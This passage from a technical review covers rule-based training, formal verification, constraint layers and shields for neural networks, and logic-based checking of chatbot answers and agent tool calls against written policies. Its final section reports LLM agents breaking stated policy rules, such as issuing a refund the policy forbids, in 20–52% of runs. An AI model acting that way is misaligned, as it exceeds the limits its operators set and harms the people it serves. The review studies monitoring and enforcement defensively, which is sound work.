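QLL matched or beat the alternatives on all four rules. The team includes two of QLL's designers, but this is little reason to doubt the ranking, because Marabou's proofs do not depend on the loss used in training. The size of QLL's lead is less certain because results varied widely between seeds. The standard deviation is 23.2 percentage points for QLL's 46.0% on digits, and 10.3 points for its 14.7% on the dice, where the test set has only 68 images.

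The paper's introduction reports 97.4% verified satisfaction for QLL on clothing and footwear, while the main results table reports 87.2%. The full results in the appendix show that both figures are correct. The higher one comes from a hardness of 1, with 84.4% accuracy, and the lower one from a hardness of 5, with 85.2% accuracy. The softest setting had the highest verified satisfaction even though it is the furthest from the exact rule. This doesn't fit the team's hypothesis that QLL works well because its formulas approximate the minimum and maximum, but the results vary too much between seeds to settle the matter.

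### How a flat loss hides violations

Like training, the attack depends on the gradient of the rule loss, which it follows upwards. The earlier frame with a pedestrian and a value of 0.4 for go has a DL2 loss of max(0.4 − 0.5, 0) = 0, which stays at 0 for any small change to the pixels. The attack therefore has no direction to follow and may miss an image only slightly further away with a value of 0.6. In QLL the same frame has a loss of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which rises towards 0 as go rises, so the attack can follow it to the violation.

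If the search for violations is weak, the images it finds during training are far from the worst violations, so the network never trains on the worst ones. An audit that uses the same search afterwards misses violations again, and the network appears to comply.

The threshold rule for digits isolates this effect because it is a single comparison with no "and" or "or". DL2, STL and QLL treat it alike, except that DL2 cuts the loss off at 0. Marabou proved the rule in 24.2% of regions after training with DL2, and in 93.4% after training with STL or QLL.

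The appendix has an even clearer case, a weaker dice rule that only forbids the network to report two opposite faces together. Networks trained on it with Gödel or Łukasiewicz logic have the same average accuracy (83.8%), verified satisfaction (12.4%) and timeout rate (5.6%) as networks trained without any rule, and the standard deviations also match. The rule loss probably had no effect on these networks. Gödel logic defines "not" as 1 when a value is exactly 0 and as 0 otherwise, which gives training no gradient to follow. Yet in attacks that used these logics, measured satisfaction was 95.0% and 97.4%.

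### Judging a retrained network

A developer who trains a network to lower a rule loss shouldn't use the same loss to show that the training worked. At a minimum, the auditor should attack the network with a different loss. Switching the attack to QLL cut the Gödel network's satisfaction under attack from 94.7% to 0.3%, so this precaution would have exposed the problem without a verifier.

Even a better attack can't prove that a rule holds. For the QLL networks on the dice rule, the QLL attack found no counterexample in 49.7% of the regions. Marabou either proved the rule or timed out in 20.6% of the regions it checked, so the rule could hold in at most about a fifth of that sample. Random sampling is even weaker evidence. For a digit network trained without the rule, 94.0% of random images near the test images satisfied it, but every region that Marabou checked contained a counterexample.

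The auditor should report proofs, counterexamples and timeouts separately, and give the size of the regions. The size matters because a network trained on large regions may be much easier to verify on smaller ones. When Flinkow and colleagues halved ε for the proofs, verified satisfaction rose from 46.0% to 88.2% for QLL on digits and from 31.0% to 85.6% for DL2 on clothing and footwear, but stayed at 0% for the Gödel network on digits. Engineers can use this by training on a larger region than the one they need to verify.

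### What it costs

Training on a rule usually makes predictions somewhat worse. QLL lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on digits and by 2.2 on clothing and footwear. The drop was larger in the 2025 study by Flinkow and colleagues, which used the rule that changing each pixel of a digit by up to 0.3 must not change any output by more than 0.05. DL2 and a fuzzy logic both increased how often the rule held under attack, from 0.5% to about 92%, but accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.0% with DL2 and to 86.3% with the fuzzy logic.

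The drone controller in that study adjusts the drone's centre of mass to keep it on a straight glide path, and its output has a total range of only 0.012. One rule required the output to change smoothly near the path. Training with fuzzy logic raised satisfaction of the rule under attack from 0% to 93.8%, but the average prediction error grew sixfold, to about 18% of the output range. A controller with errors that large might obey the rule but still fly the drone badly. The study used no verifier, so its satisfaction figures may be too high for the reasons above.

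The 2026 tests also used very small networks, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels, far fewer than any network that drives a car. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training. Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments "purely demonstrative". The same rule was also harder to prove on Fashion-MNIST than on digits. Marabou proved it for only 23.2% of Fashion-MNIST regions with QLL and for none with any other logic.

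### Where training on rules has helped

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a small robotic car. They photographed a track made of Lego road plates and trained a network on 385 images to locate the track's centre. The rule was that small changes to an image should barely move the predicted point. Training with Gödel logic made the network satisfy this rule far more often in tests and improved its predictions on images designed to cause errors.

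They then tried and failed to prove the rule. Alpha-beta-CROWN was unsuitable without modification because the network predicts coordinates instead of a class. Of four other verifiers, two did not support the network's design, one returned an error and one was inconclusive. Another tool, NNV, returned limits, but they were too wide to be useful. For a change of 0.001 in brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, it placed the horizontal coordinate between 8 and 107 on an image 112 pixels wide. For the network trained without the rule, the limits were 9 and 107. Bukhari and colleagues partly blame layers that many verifiers can't process, so engineers who want a proof should choose the verifier before they design the network.

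Rules can also improve predictions when data is scarce. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* describes networks that predict the outcome of a case, such as a hospital stay, from its first few recorded events. On records of sepsis patients, a standard network had an F1 score of 70.6 out of 100. However, adding all the available rules to a Logic Tensor Network reduced the score to 18.8, because the network satisfied many of them trivially instead of learning to predict.

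A two-stage method raised it to 75.8. For five epochs, the data counted four times as much as the rules. The researchers then gave each rule a score,

g = s̄ · e^(−λ · Var(s))

where s̄ is the rule's average satisfaction on validation cases, Var(s) is its variance and λ sets the penalty for inconsistency. They discarded rules below a threshold and continued training with the rest. On a second test set, which they had deliberately filled with cases that follow the rules, the F1 score rose from 73.3 to 90.0. That set favours a network trained on those rules, so the gain on ordinary cases, about five points, is the better guide.

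This kind of pruning suits prediction but can undermine an audit. The score g is low for a rule that the network often breaks, so the method tends to discard the rules an auditor should worry about most. It can also keep a rule whose condition almost never applies, since such a rule has high satisfaction and little variance. Developers may train on whichever rules help, but the auditor has to check the network against the full specification, including every rule dropped from training.

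## Building the rules into the network or checking them at run time

A network trained to follow a rule usually still violates it on some inputs. Engineers can prevent these violations with a **constraint layer**, the final step in the network, which never returns a forbidden combination of outputs. If the system takes actions, they can also add a **shield**, a separate monitor that blocks forbidden actions before the system carries them out.

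### A constraint layer, step by step

Suppose the driving network returns 0.2 for a pedestrian, 0.9 for a red light and 0.7 for go. With a cut-off of 0.5, the car would go at a red light. A constraint layer multiplies the outputs to get a probability for each combination of the three symbols. It then sets the probabilities of forbidden combinations to 0 and divides the others by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

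| Pedestrian | Red light | Go | Before | One-way rule | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.024 | allowed | 0.067 |
| no | no | yes | 0.056 | allowed | 0.157 |
| no | yes | no | 0.216 | allowed | 0.607 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.504 | forbidden | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 0.006 | allowed | 0.017 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.014 | forbidden | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.054 | allowed | 0.152 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.126 | forbidden | 0 |

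The probabilities of the allowed combinations add up to 0.356 before the division. Afterwards, the probability of going drops from 0.7 to 0.157, and the most likely combination is a red light with the car stopped.

The layer has also lowered the probability of a red light, from 0.9 to 0.76. The rule doesn't determine whether the network was wrong about the light or about going, so the layer adjusts both. If the network returns 0.95 for go, the most likely allowed combination is "no pedestrian, no red light, go", with a probability of 0.60. The layer then removes the contradiction by discarding the red light, and the car drives on. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the probabilities of the concepts fixed and applying the rule only to the action. The probability of go is then multiplied by the probability that the road is clear, which gives 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076. An auditor should therefore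 check which outputs a layer is allowed to change.

### Layers for yes/no rules

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, write the same calculation as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the network's probability for the combination y, and c is 1 if the rules allow y and 0 otherwise. Z is the weighted model count, the sum of q · c over all combinations. Ahmed and colleagues avoid listing every combination by compiling q and c into circuits, which are graphs of additions and multiplications. If the two circuits split up the symbols in compatible ways, the computing time grows with the product of their sizes.

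The layer's q does not have to treat the symbols as independent. In the earlier example, the system can't tell whether the red or the green light is on. If q gave each light an independent probability of 0.5, the layer would remove "both" and give one third to each of the other combinations, including "neither". A mixture of two simple models, one for red and one for green, gives each light a probability of one half and "neither" 0.

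The experiments compared this layer with semantic loss, which penalises violations only during training. One task was to find the shortest path between two points in a small grid with missing connections. Another was to find the route with the lowest total weight across a map from the game Warcraft II, and a third was to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi.

| Task | Result | Plain network | Semantic loss | Constraint layer |
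|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path in a 4 × 4 grid | Valid | 7.0% | 75.2% | 100% |
| | Exactly right | 5.6% | 28.5% | 37.6% |
| Route on a 12 × 12 map | Valid | 56.9% | 61.2% | 100% |
| | Exactly right | 55.0% | 59.4% | 78.2% |
| Sushi ranking | Valid | 2.7% | 69.8% | 100% |
| | Exactly right | 1.0% | 15.0% | 20.8% |

On the game maps, the plain network labelled 97.7% of the squares correctly. That leaves about three errors per map, and a single error can break a route. The layer labelled fewer squares correctly, 96.3%, because a valid route that differs from the best one may differ in many squares. According to Ahmed and colleagues, its routes were nearly as good as the best ones. In the small grid, however, 62.4% of the paths were valid but wrong.

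In *CCN+*, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues correct the outputs with inference rules in the last layer and adapt the training loss to match. For the driving rule, such a step could cap the value for "go" at 1 minus the value for a red light, which would lower "go" from 0.7 to 0.1 and leave the red light at 0.9. They tested CCN+ on 19 datasets, including ROAD-R. Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024) report in *PiShield* that CCN+ raised detection accuracy on ROAD-R from 28.8 to 30.3 out of 100 while satisfying all 243 rules.

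PiShield is a software package that builds such layers from a file of rules. Users can include the layer in training or add it to a trained network. The layer enforces the file exactly as written, including any mistakes. In one of the package's examples, the outputs are "traffic light", "red", "yellow" and "green", and the rules are meant to make every traffic light show exactly one colour. But all four rules apply only if the network reports a traffic light, so they don't rule out colours without one. They allow 11 of the 16 possible combinations, including "red and green, but no traffic light", although only four make sense.

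### Layers for rules about numbers

Rules about distances and speeds need a different kind of layer. Suppose a network plans where the car will stop, a pedestrian crossing lies 20 to 28 metres ahead, and the free road ends at 50 metres. The car may not stop on the crossing, so the allowed positions run from 0 to 20 and from 28 to 50 metres. This set is not *convex*, because it contains 20 and 28 but not the points between them.

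*Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) introduces the Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL), which enforces any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". If a number breaks the rules, DRL moves it to the nearest allowed value.

| Planned stopping point | After the layer |
|---|---|
| 15 m | 15 m |
| 22 m | 20 m |
| 25 m | 28 m |
| 60 m | 50 m |

The nearest allowed value is not always the safest. For example, choosing it turns a plan to stop at 25 metres into a plan to drive across the whole crossing.

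When several numbers depend on one another, DRL fixes them in an order that the engineer chooses. Before training, it works out which conditions the earlier numbers must meet so that the later ones still have an allowed value. Let s be the nearest point at which the car can stop and e the end of the free road. An allowed stopping point exists only if

s ≤ e and (s ≤ 20 or e ≥ 28)

Suppose the car is going too fast to stop before 22 metres and another vehicle blocks the road at 25, so that no stopping point satisfies the rules. If s and e are both outputs of the network and DRL adjusts e second, it raises e from 25 to 28. The output then satisfies the rules, but only by including three metres of free road that the network did not detect. Engineers can instead treat s and e as fixed measurements, but then the layer has no output that satisfies the rules, and the car needs an emergency procedure.

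Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that DRL's output satisfies any finite, consistent set of rules. They tested it on programs that generate tables of artificial data, such as records of house sales. One rule was that homes in two expensive postcodes cost more than $400,000. Without DRL, between 7% and 100% of the generated rows broke a rule, depending on the program and dataset, while none did with it. Generating 1,000 rows took 0.10 to 0.22 seconds with DRL and 0.05 to 0.15 without it. Discarding invalid rows and generating replacements took 0.37 to 1.54 seconds on four datasets and produced nothing in 24 hours on the fifth, where every row broke a rule. But the number of derived conditions can grow very quickly, so a large rule set may be impractical to compile.

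DRL returns a single corrected value. For a probability distribution over positions, Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, follow the same steps as in the first table but replace the sum with an integral. In their layer, called PAL, the network returns the coefficients λᵢ of a polynomial that describes how likely each position is. PAL sets the polynomial to 0 outside the allowed region and divides it by its integral over that region, which equals

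λ₁η₁ + λ₂η₂ + …

Each η is the integral of one term of the polynomial and depends only on the region, so PAL computes the η values once, before training, by cutting the region into triangles. With the largest polynomial in the experiments, this took 17 seconds on one of the maps.

The maps came from drone videos of pedestrians, cyclists and cars at Stanford University, and people had marked the areas where nobody could walk or drive. The networks predicted the rest of a path from five of its points. A standard network gave blocked areas an average probability of 14% to 21%, and up to 70% on some paths, while PAL always gave them 0%. PAL also typically assigned 1.3 to 1.8 times as much probability density to the places people actually went. But its allowed region has to be right, because if a cyclist cut across an area marked as blocked, PAL would have given that path a probability of 0. When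 predicting what other people will do, engineers should enforce only rules that nobody can break, while the car's own plan can also follow rules that people sometimes ignore.

### Shields for systems that act

A shield sits between the world and a system that chooses actions. In its exact form, a shield looks up which actions the rules allow in the current situation and replaces any other action the system proposes with an allowed one. Despite their name, PiShield's "Shield Layers" are constraint layers.

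The shield has to act before the car breaks the rule. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, so a shield that checks only whether the car is crossing the stop line would react too late. It must force the car to brake while at least 14 metres remain, which requires a model of how the car moves as well as the traffic rule. The guarantee fails on ice if the model assumes a dry road.

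An exact shield also needs a definite answer to whether the light is red. Yang and colleagues proposed a probabilistic form in 2023, which uses the probability that each action is safe. With π(a) for the system's original probability of choosing action a, the new probability is

π⁺(a) = π(a) · P(safe | a) / Σ π(b) · P(safe | b)

where the sum covers all actions b. In the first example, going is safe with a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and stopping is always safe under the one-way rule. The probability of going becomes 0.7 × 0.08 / (0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.157, the same as with the constraint layer.

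The probabilistic shield adjusts for moderate probabilities of danger that a cut-off ignores. If the network returns 0.45 for a red light and 0.1 for a pedestrian, an exact shield with a cut-off of 0.5 does nothing, while the probabilistic shield lowers the probability of going from 0.7 to 0.54. Its formula is also smooth, so engineers can train the system together with its shield. But reweighting only makes an unsafe action less likely. If the car drew a new action ten times a second, each time with a probability of 0.157 of going, it would have an 82% chance of going at least once within a second. For a rule that must never fail, engineers need the exact shield or a cut-off on the final probability.

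### Which methods guarantee valid outputs

Marconato and colleagues compare several methods by whether they still apply the rules after training. The table extends their comparison to the layers and shields described above.

| Method | Use of the rules after training | Can it return a forbidden output? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss and other rule losses | None | Yes |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Choose the decision that best fits the most likely concepts | Yes, if those concepts already break a rule |
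| DeepProbLog | Give forbidden outputs a probability of 0 | No |
| CCN+, semantic probabilistic layers, DRL, PAL | Correct or exclude forbidden outputs | No |
| Exact shield | Replaces forbidden actions | No, if its facts and model are right |
| Probabilistic shield | Makes unsafe actions less likely | Yes |

Even a semantic loss of 0 on the training data does not guarantee that a network will follow the rules on new data. Logic Tensor Networks apply the rules when computing a decision, but only after setting each concept to its most likely value. If a network returns 0.6 for a red light and 0.6 for a green light on the same signal, both count as present, and no decision can satisfy the rule that a signal is never both red and green.

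A guarantee about outputs doesn't mean the network has learned better concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that semantic loss and probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog have the same effect on the underlying network if training succeeds completely. Semantic loss needs less memory after training, because engineers can discard the compiled rules. Flinkow and colleagues point out that a rule loss works with any network design, including one with a constraint layer, so engineers can combine the two approaches.

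### A valid output can still be wrong

A constraint layer checks only the network's own symbols, so it can't correct the error when the network misses a pedestrian. If someone steps out at dusk and the network returns 0.05 for a pedestrian, 0.05 for a red light and 0.9 for go, the layer lowers the probability of going only from 0.9 to 0.89.

The layer also makes some of the auditor's measurements useless. The violation rate measured on the network's own symbols is now 0 by design, so the auditor has to compare the car's actions with human labels. It is more informative to record the total probability of the allowed combinations before the division. A low total, such as the 0.356 in the first example, means that the network gave much of its probability to combinations the rules forbid. The total for the missed pedestrian is 0.91, which gives no warning of the error.

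A shield can do better here if it gets its facts from a source other than the network. For example, a shield that uses radar may stop a car for a pedestrian whom the camera network missed. If the shield reuses the network's concepts, it inherits their errors, including any reasoning shortcuts.

### Scallop systems under attack

*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) tests whether built-in rules make a system harder to fool. The researchers used Scallop, a programming language in which a logic program processes a network's outputs. To save computing time, Scallop considers only the k most likely ways to derive each answer. They compared Scallop systems with plain networks that processed the images or sound in the same way but had to learn the reasoning from examples, and attacked both with small, deliberately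 chosen changes to the inputs. The table shows results for k = 3, where "lost" is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removed.

| Task | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, Scallop | Lost, plain | Lost, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three handwritten digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Add five handwritten digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
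| Photos in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Leaves in eleven classes | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Dots and paths (Pathfinder) | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |

Scallop helped when the rules were exact arithmetic. The program always adds correctly, so an attacker can only change how the network reads a digit. The best evidence for this comes from the two tasks where both systems were accurate. The five-digit addition task is weaker evidence because the plain network never learned to do it.

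On the photos, Scallop had to identify each object from 11 properties, such as "has wheels" or "has antlers". Rules based on such properties are less reliable than arithmetic, because an aircraft in flight may have retracted its wheels and most female deer have no antlers. The Scallop system was about six percentage points less accurate than the plain network, and both lost nearly all their accuracy under the attack.

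The Pathfinder result shows how a reasoning shortcut can leave a system vulnerable to attack. The network had to mark the dots in each image and the connections between neighbouring pixels, and the program worked out the answer from them. When Richards and colleagues plotted these symbols, they found that the network used the same small region in every image and switched a single dot on or off to produce the answer, so the program was reasoning correctly about dots that weren't in the image. An attack of only ten steps, compared with 100 or more in the other tests, removed 99% of the system's accuracy.

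Richards and colleagues conclude that shortcuts make a system easier to attack, but one task is weak evidence for that, especially since the Scallop systems for leaves and spoken words also lost more accuracy than the plain networks, and the study reports no shortcuts in those systems. The plots are more useful to an auditor. Both Pathfinder systems were right about 73% of the time, so accuracy did not reveal the problem, and the plain network had no dots or connections to plot.

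## Checking language models and agents against written rules

An airline that uses a large language model to answer questions about refunds wants the answers to follow its written refund policy. No verifier can prove that the model will follow the policy on every question a passenger might ask, so auditors check what the model produces. They may check a single answer, a set of related answers, or a log of the model's actions if it can take any.

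### Why proofs do not reach the whole model

The most obvious obstacle is that language models are far larger than any network in the verification competitions. But a faster verifier would not be enough. A proof needs a defined region of inputs, and nobody can define one that covers all the ways of asking for a refund. The model also generates an answer one piece at a time and takes each piece as input for the next, so the verifier would have to chain 200 copies of the network to check an answer of 200 pieces. Finally, no output of the network represents "this passenger is due a refund", so someone has to extract that claim from the text. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* calls requirements on deep networks "notoriously difficult to check" in general.

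Chiatti and colleagues note that some algorithms steer a language model so that its output always fits a given grammar. Such an algorithm could guarantee that every refund request contains a booking number and an amount, whether or not the refund is due.

### From a refund policy to a verdict

The usual method is to translate the text into logic and check it with a solver. In *LINC* (2023), a language model translated English statements into first-order logic, and a theorem prover returned "true", "false" or "uncertain". Amazon Web Services now sells a version for company policies, called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by its designers An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues posted the paper's first version in November 2025.

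One of their examples is Ryanair's refund policy. Near the beginning, the policy rules out a refund for passengers who did not travel although their flight operated. Later it lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. A language model translated these passages into two rules:

operated ∧ ¬travelled → ¬refund

denied_boarding → refund

A passenger then writes that the flight operated but they did not travel because they were denied boarding. The chatbot answers that a refund is due. Language models translate this exchange into facts P (operated, not travelled, denied boarding) and a claim C (refund). An SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about true/false values and numbers can all hold at once, checks P and C against the rules M.

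The solver first checks whether M and P can be true together. Here they can't, because one rule forbids the refund and the other requires it. The service therefore returns "impossible" and shows the two rules, which tells the airline that the translation missed an exception. Without this first check, the solver would accept any claim at all, because everything follows from a contradiction. The corrected first rule is

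operated ∧ ¬travelled ∧ ¬denied_boarding → ¬refund

After that, the verdict depends on whether the claim can be true and whether it can be false, given the rules and facts.

| Passenger's facts | Chatbot's claim | Can it be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight operated, passenger denied boarding | Refund due | yes | no | Valid |
| Flight operated, passenger overslept | Refund due | no | yes | Invalid |
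| Flight operated, passenger did not travel | No refund | yes | yes | Undetermined |

For the last row, the solver can return one scenario in which the answer is right and another in which it is wrong. The scenarios differ in why the passenger did not travel, which the chatbot should have asked.

A solver is most useful when several conditions interact. In another of An and colleagues' examples, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says this is not enough. With the usual 40% senior discount, the visit costs $35.75 including fees and tax. But the senior can buy $15 of credit for $9. Using credit reduces the discount to 25%, yet the total falls to $35.34. The solver found this case, while two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

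### Where errors enter

| Step | Possible error | Effect in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the policy | An exception is missing | The check rejects a correct answer |
| Translating the exchange | "Didn't travel" becomes "denied boarding" | The check approves a refund that is not due |
| Solving | The arithmetic is too hard | No verdict |
| Reading the verdict | Staff take "valid" to cover the whole answer | A false statement elsewhere in the answer gets through |

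Mistakes in the first two steps are the most troublesome. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates translations that do not run from those that run but mean something else. Software automatically reports a translation that does not run, but one with the wrong meaning produces a normal-looking verdict.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) analyzes 41 wrong verdicts, none of which were caused by the solver. The checker wrongly accepted 23 texts, in every case because the language model GPT-4.1 altered the text while passing it to the checking code. Of the 18 texts it wrongly rejected, 12 involved requirements about meaning that GPT-4.1 had misjudged, and only one involved a requirement that the model had invented. An auditor should therefore compare the text that reached the checking code with the original, which takes one line of code.

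According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables capture. In the documentation's example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the claim may still be judged valid.

### How faithfully models translate policies

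Translation quality depends heavily on the language the model writes in. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, the open model gemma4-31b had an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1 when it reasoned step by step and wrote the rules for CPMpy, a Python library for constraints. It scored 0.72 in DIMACS, a format in which every symbol is a number. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.98 and 0.69. Developers can avoid much of this error by having the model write in a readable language and using ordinary software to convert the result.

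Legal reasoning is harder. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), five models turned legal problems into solver code and had three attempts to repair code that failed. Claude misclassified the fewest cases (25.5%) and Llama the most (63.2%). Llama's code was still unusable after these attempts in 28.7% of cases. Claude's code was always usable, so all its errors came from code that ran but gave the wrong result.

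A solver can score a translation by testing whether it is logically equivalent to a reference translation. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) uses this test, but a language model wrote the reference translations too, so a match shows only that two machine translations agree. A new policy usually has no reference translation, and researchers have proposed several substitutes.

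In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again. If a solver finds the two formulas equivalent, they count this as evidence that the translation is faithful. They tested the method on Texas statutes. It should detect unstable translations well but can miss omissions. If the first translation drops an exception, such as one for denied boarding, the English version will lack it too, and the second formula will be equivalent to the first.

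In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification and checking code, along with a proof in the language Lean that the code matches the specification. The proof rules out bugs in the code, but it does not cover the step from English to the specification, where the refund exception was lost.

In *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), a judge that read the rules in English accepted 30 checks on translations. Formal tests confirmed all but one (96%) of the checks they could decide. They could not decide another six or seven because a relevant fact appeared only in the English text.

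People still have to read the rules. *Soteria* (2026) describes a few hours of work on each of three benchmarks' policies, mostly reading the policy and checking the generated rules. Its researchers still found wrongly encoded and missing rules later, when they examined the results. Larger policies take far more effort. An and colleagues' system turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables, and few organisations will review all of those by hand.

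### Amazon's checks in numbers

When AWS released the service, it advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" (AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025)). It repeated the 99% figure in June 2026 (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026)). In the main test in the paper by An and colleagues, however, the service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers.

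The test used 563 questions with answers, based on 59 documents, and 377 of the answers were correct. The researchers produced most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing the conclusion. They ran each case three times, for 1,689 decisions, and used automatically translated policies that nobody had corrected.

| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Soundness |
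|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| AWS service, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 5.4% | 32.4% | 98.2% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 55.0% | 97.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 21.1% | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| LINC | 0.2% | 6.6% | 99.9% |

In the paper, *soundness* means 1 minus the share of all decisions that wrongly approve an answer. The AWS service wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. This measure is lenient, because a checker that approved everything would still score 67% (two-thirds of the answers were correct), and one that approved nothing would score 100%. The service's accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that are right, was 42.4%. The advertised 99% may come from another test, but it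 is much closer to the soundness figure than to any measure of how well the service detects correct answers.

The practical effect for an airline depends on how often its chatbot is right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct. At the rates in the table, the service would approve about 134 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. The approved answers would be very reliable, but the other 864 would need a revision or a human reader, even though 766 of them were correct. An and colleagues accept this trade because a wrong promise to a customer can do real harm. That seems reasonable for a bank whose staff can take over, but much less so for a service that has to answer by itself.

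The approval rate is low partly because three language models translate each exchange and, by default, all three must agree. The confidence in a claim is the share of translations that support it. Requiring all three to agree cut wrong approvals from 4.8% to 1.8%, but the translators may all make the same mistake, as can happen with the ensembles used to detect reasoning shortcuts.

Some of the benefit also comes from the extracted rules rather than the solver. When An and colleagues gave the three language-model judges these rules instead of the original document, wrong approvals fell from 5.0% to 3.5% and correct approvals fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. These rates are close to those of the solver with a single translation.

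Several hours of human corrections to the Ryanair policy raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 out of 18. With only 18 wrong answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence. The people correcting the policy had also already used some of the test cases.

The chatbot can also use the solver's scenarios to rewrite a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The service itself judged whether the rewriting had worked, so this result has the same weakness as measuring a retrained network by its own training loss. On the main dataset, ten rounds raised approvals from 10.5% to 23.6%, but the panel of language-model judges disagreed with roughly four in ten of those approvals. The panel is too strict,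 so many of the disputed answers may be fine, but the approval rate can't show whether they are.

Amazon's own researchers made all these measurements, and no one else seems to have published a test. The researchers acknowledge that mechanically altered answers may differ from the mistakes chatbots actually make.

### Checking what an agent does

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a function that looks up a booking or pays out money. Its log lists each call with its inputs and results. For the refund agent, part of a log might read:

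1. get_booking(K7): operated = yes, travelled = no, denied_boarding = no
2. issue_refund(K7)

The second call breaks the rule. Here the auditor doesn't need a language model to extract the facts, because the booking system has already recorded them under fixed names. The rule can also cover the order of calls, for instance by requiring a booking lookup before any refund. Software can check the rule after the calls have been made, or before each call as a kind of shield.

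Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined how many rules for agents can be checked this way. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. Of these, 61% had no stated rules for the agent, and another 24% had only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe". They then took 126 rules from three benchmarks for specialised agents and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 (74%). Nearly all of the 93 needed only a simple check, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it.

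They also measured how often agents broke such rules when the rules appeared only in their instructions.

| Task and model | Runs that broke a rule | Tasks completed without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

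With the checks on, the violation rate is zero by design, as with any exact shield. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as they did without the checks. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent can see from the error message what went wrong and try something else. The gains on airline bookings are too small to be statistically reliable, and newer models would probably break fewer rules. Still, the checks are easy to add. According to the airline benchmark's own policy, the booking system does not enforce the cancellation rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) added the missing check by replacing a single function.

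Writing the checks by hand takes time, so Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a language model translate the 88-rule medical policy from Hong and colleagues' study into Cedar, a language for access rules. They then replayed recorded runs against the generated rules. The rules blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs that had already passed the handwritten checks for 23 rules. They blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record.

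Mondl and colleagues, who work for a company that develops such software, attribute this to broader coverage of the policy. The rules could equally be too strict, and the paper reports no rate of wrongly blocked actions. Across all the replayed runs, the two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before changing a record. Each fired 416 times, perhaps on every attempted change. Cedar keeps no record of earlier steps, so whether it can detect a confirmation depends on what the surrounding software passes to it. An auditor would have to read a sample of the blocked calls to find out which explanation is right.

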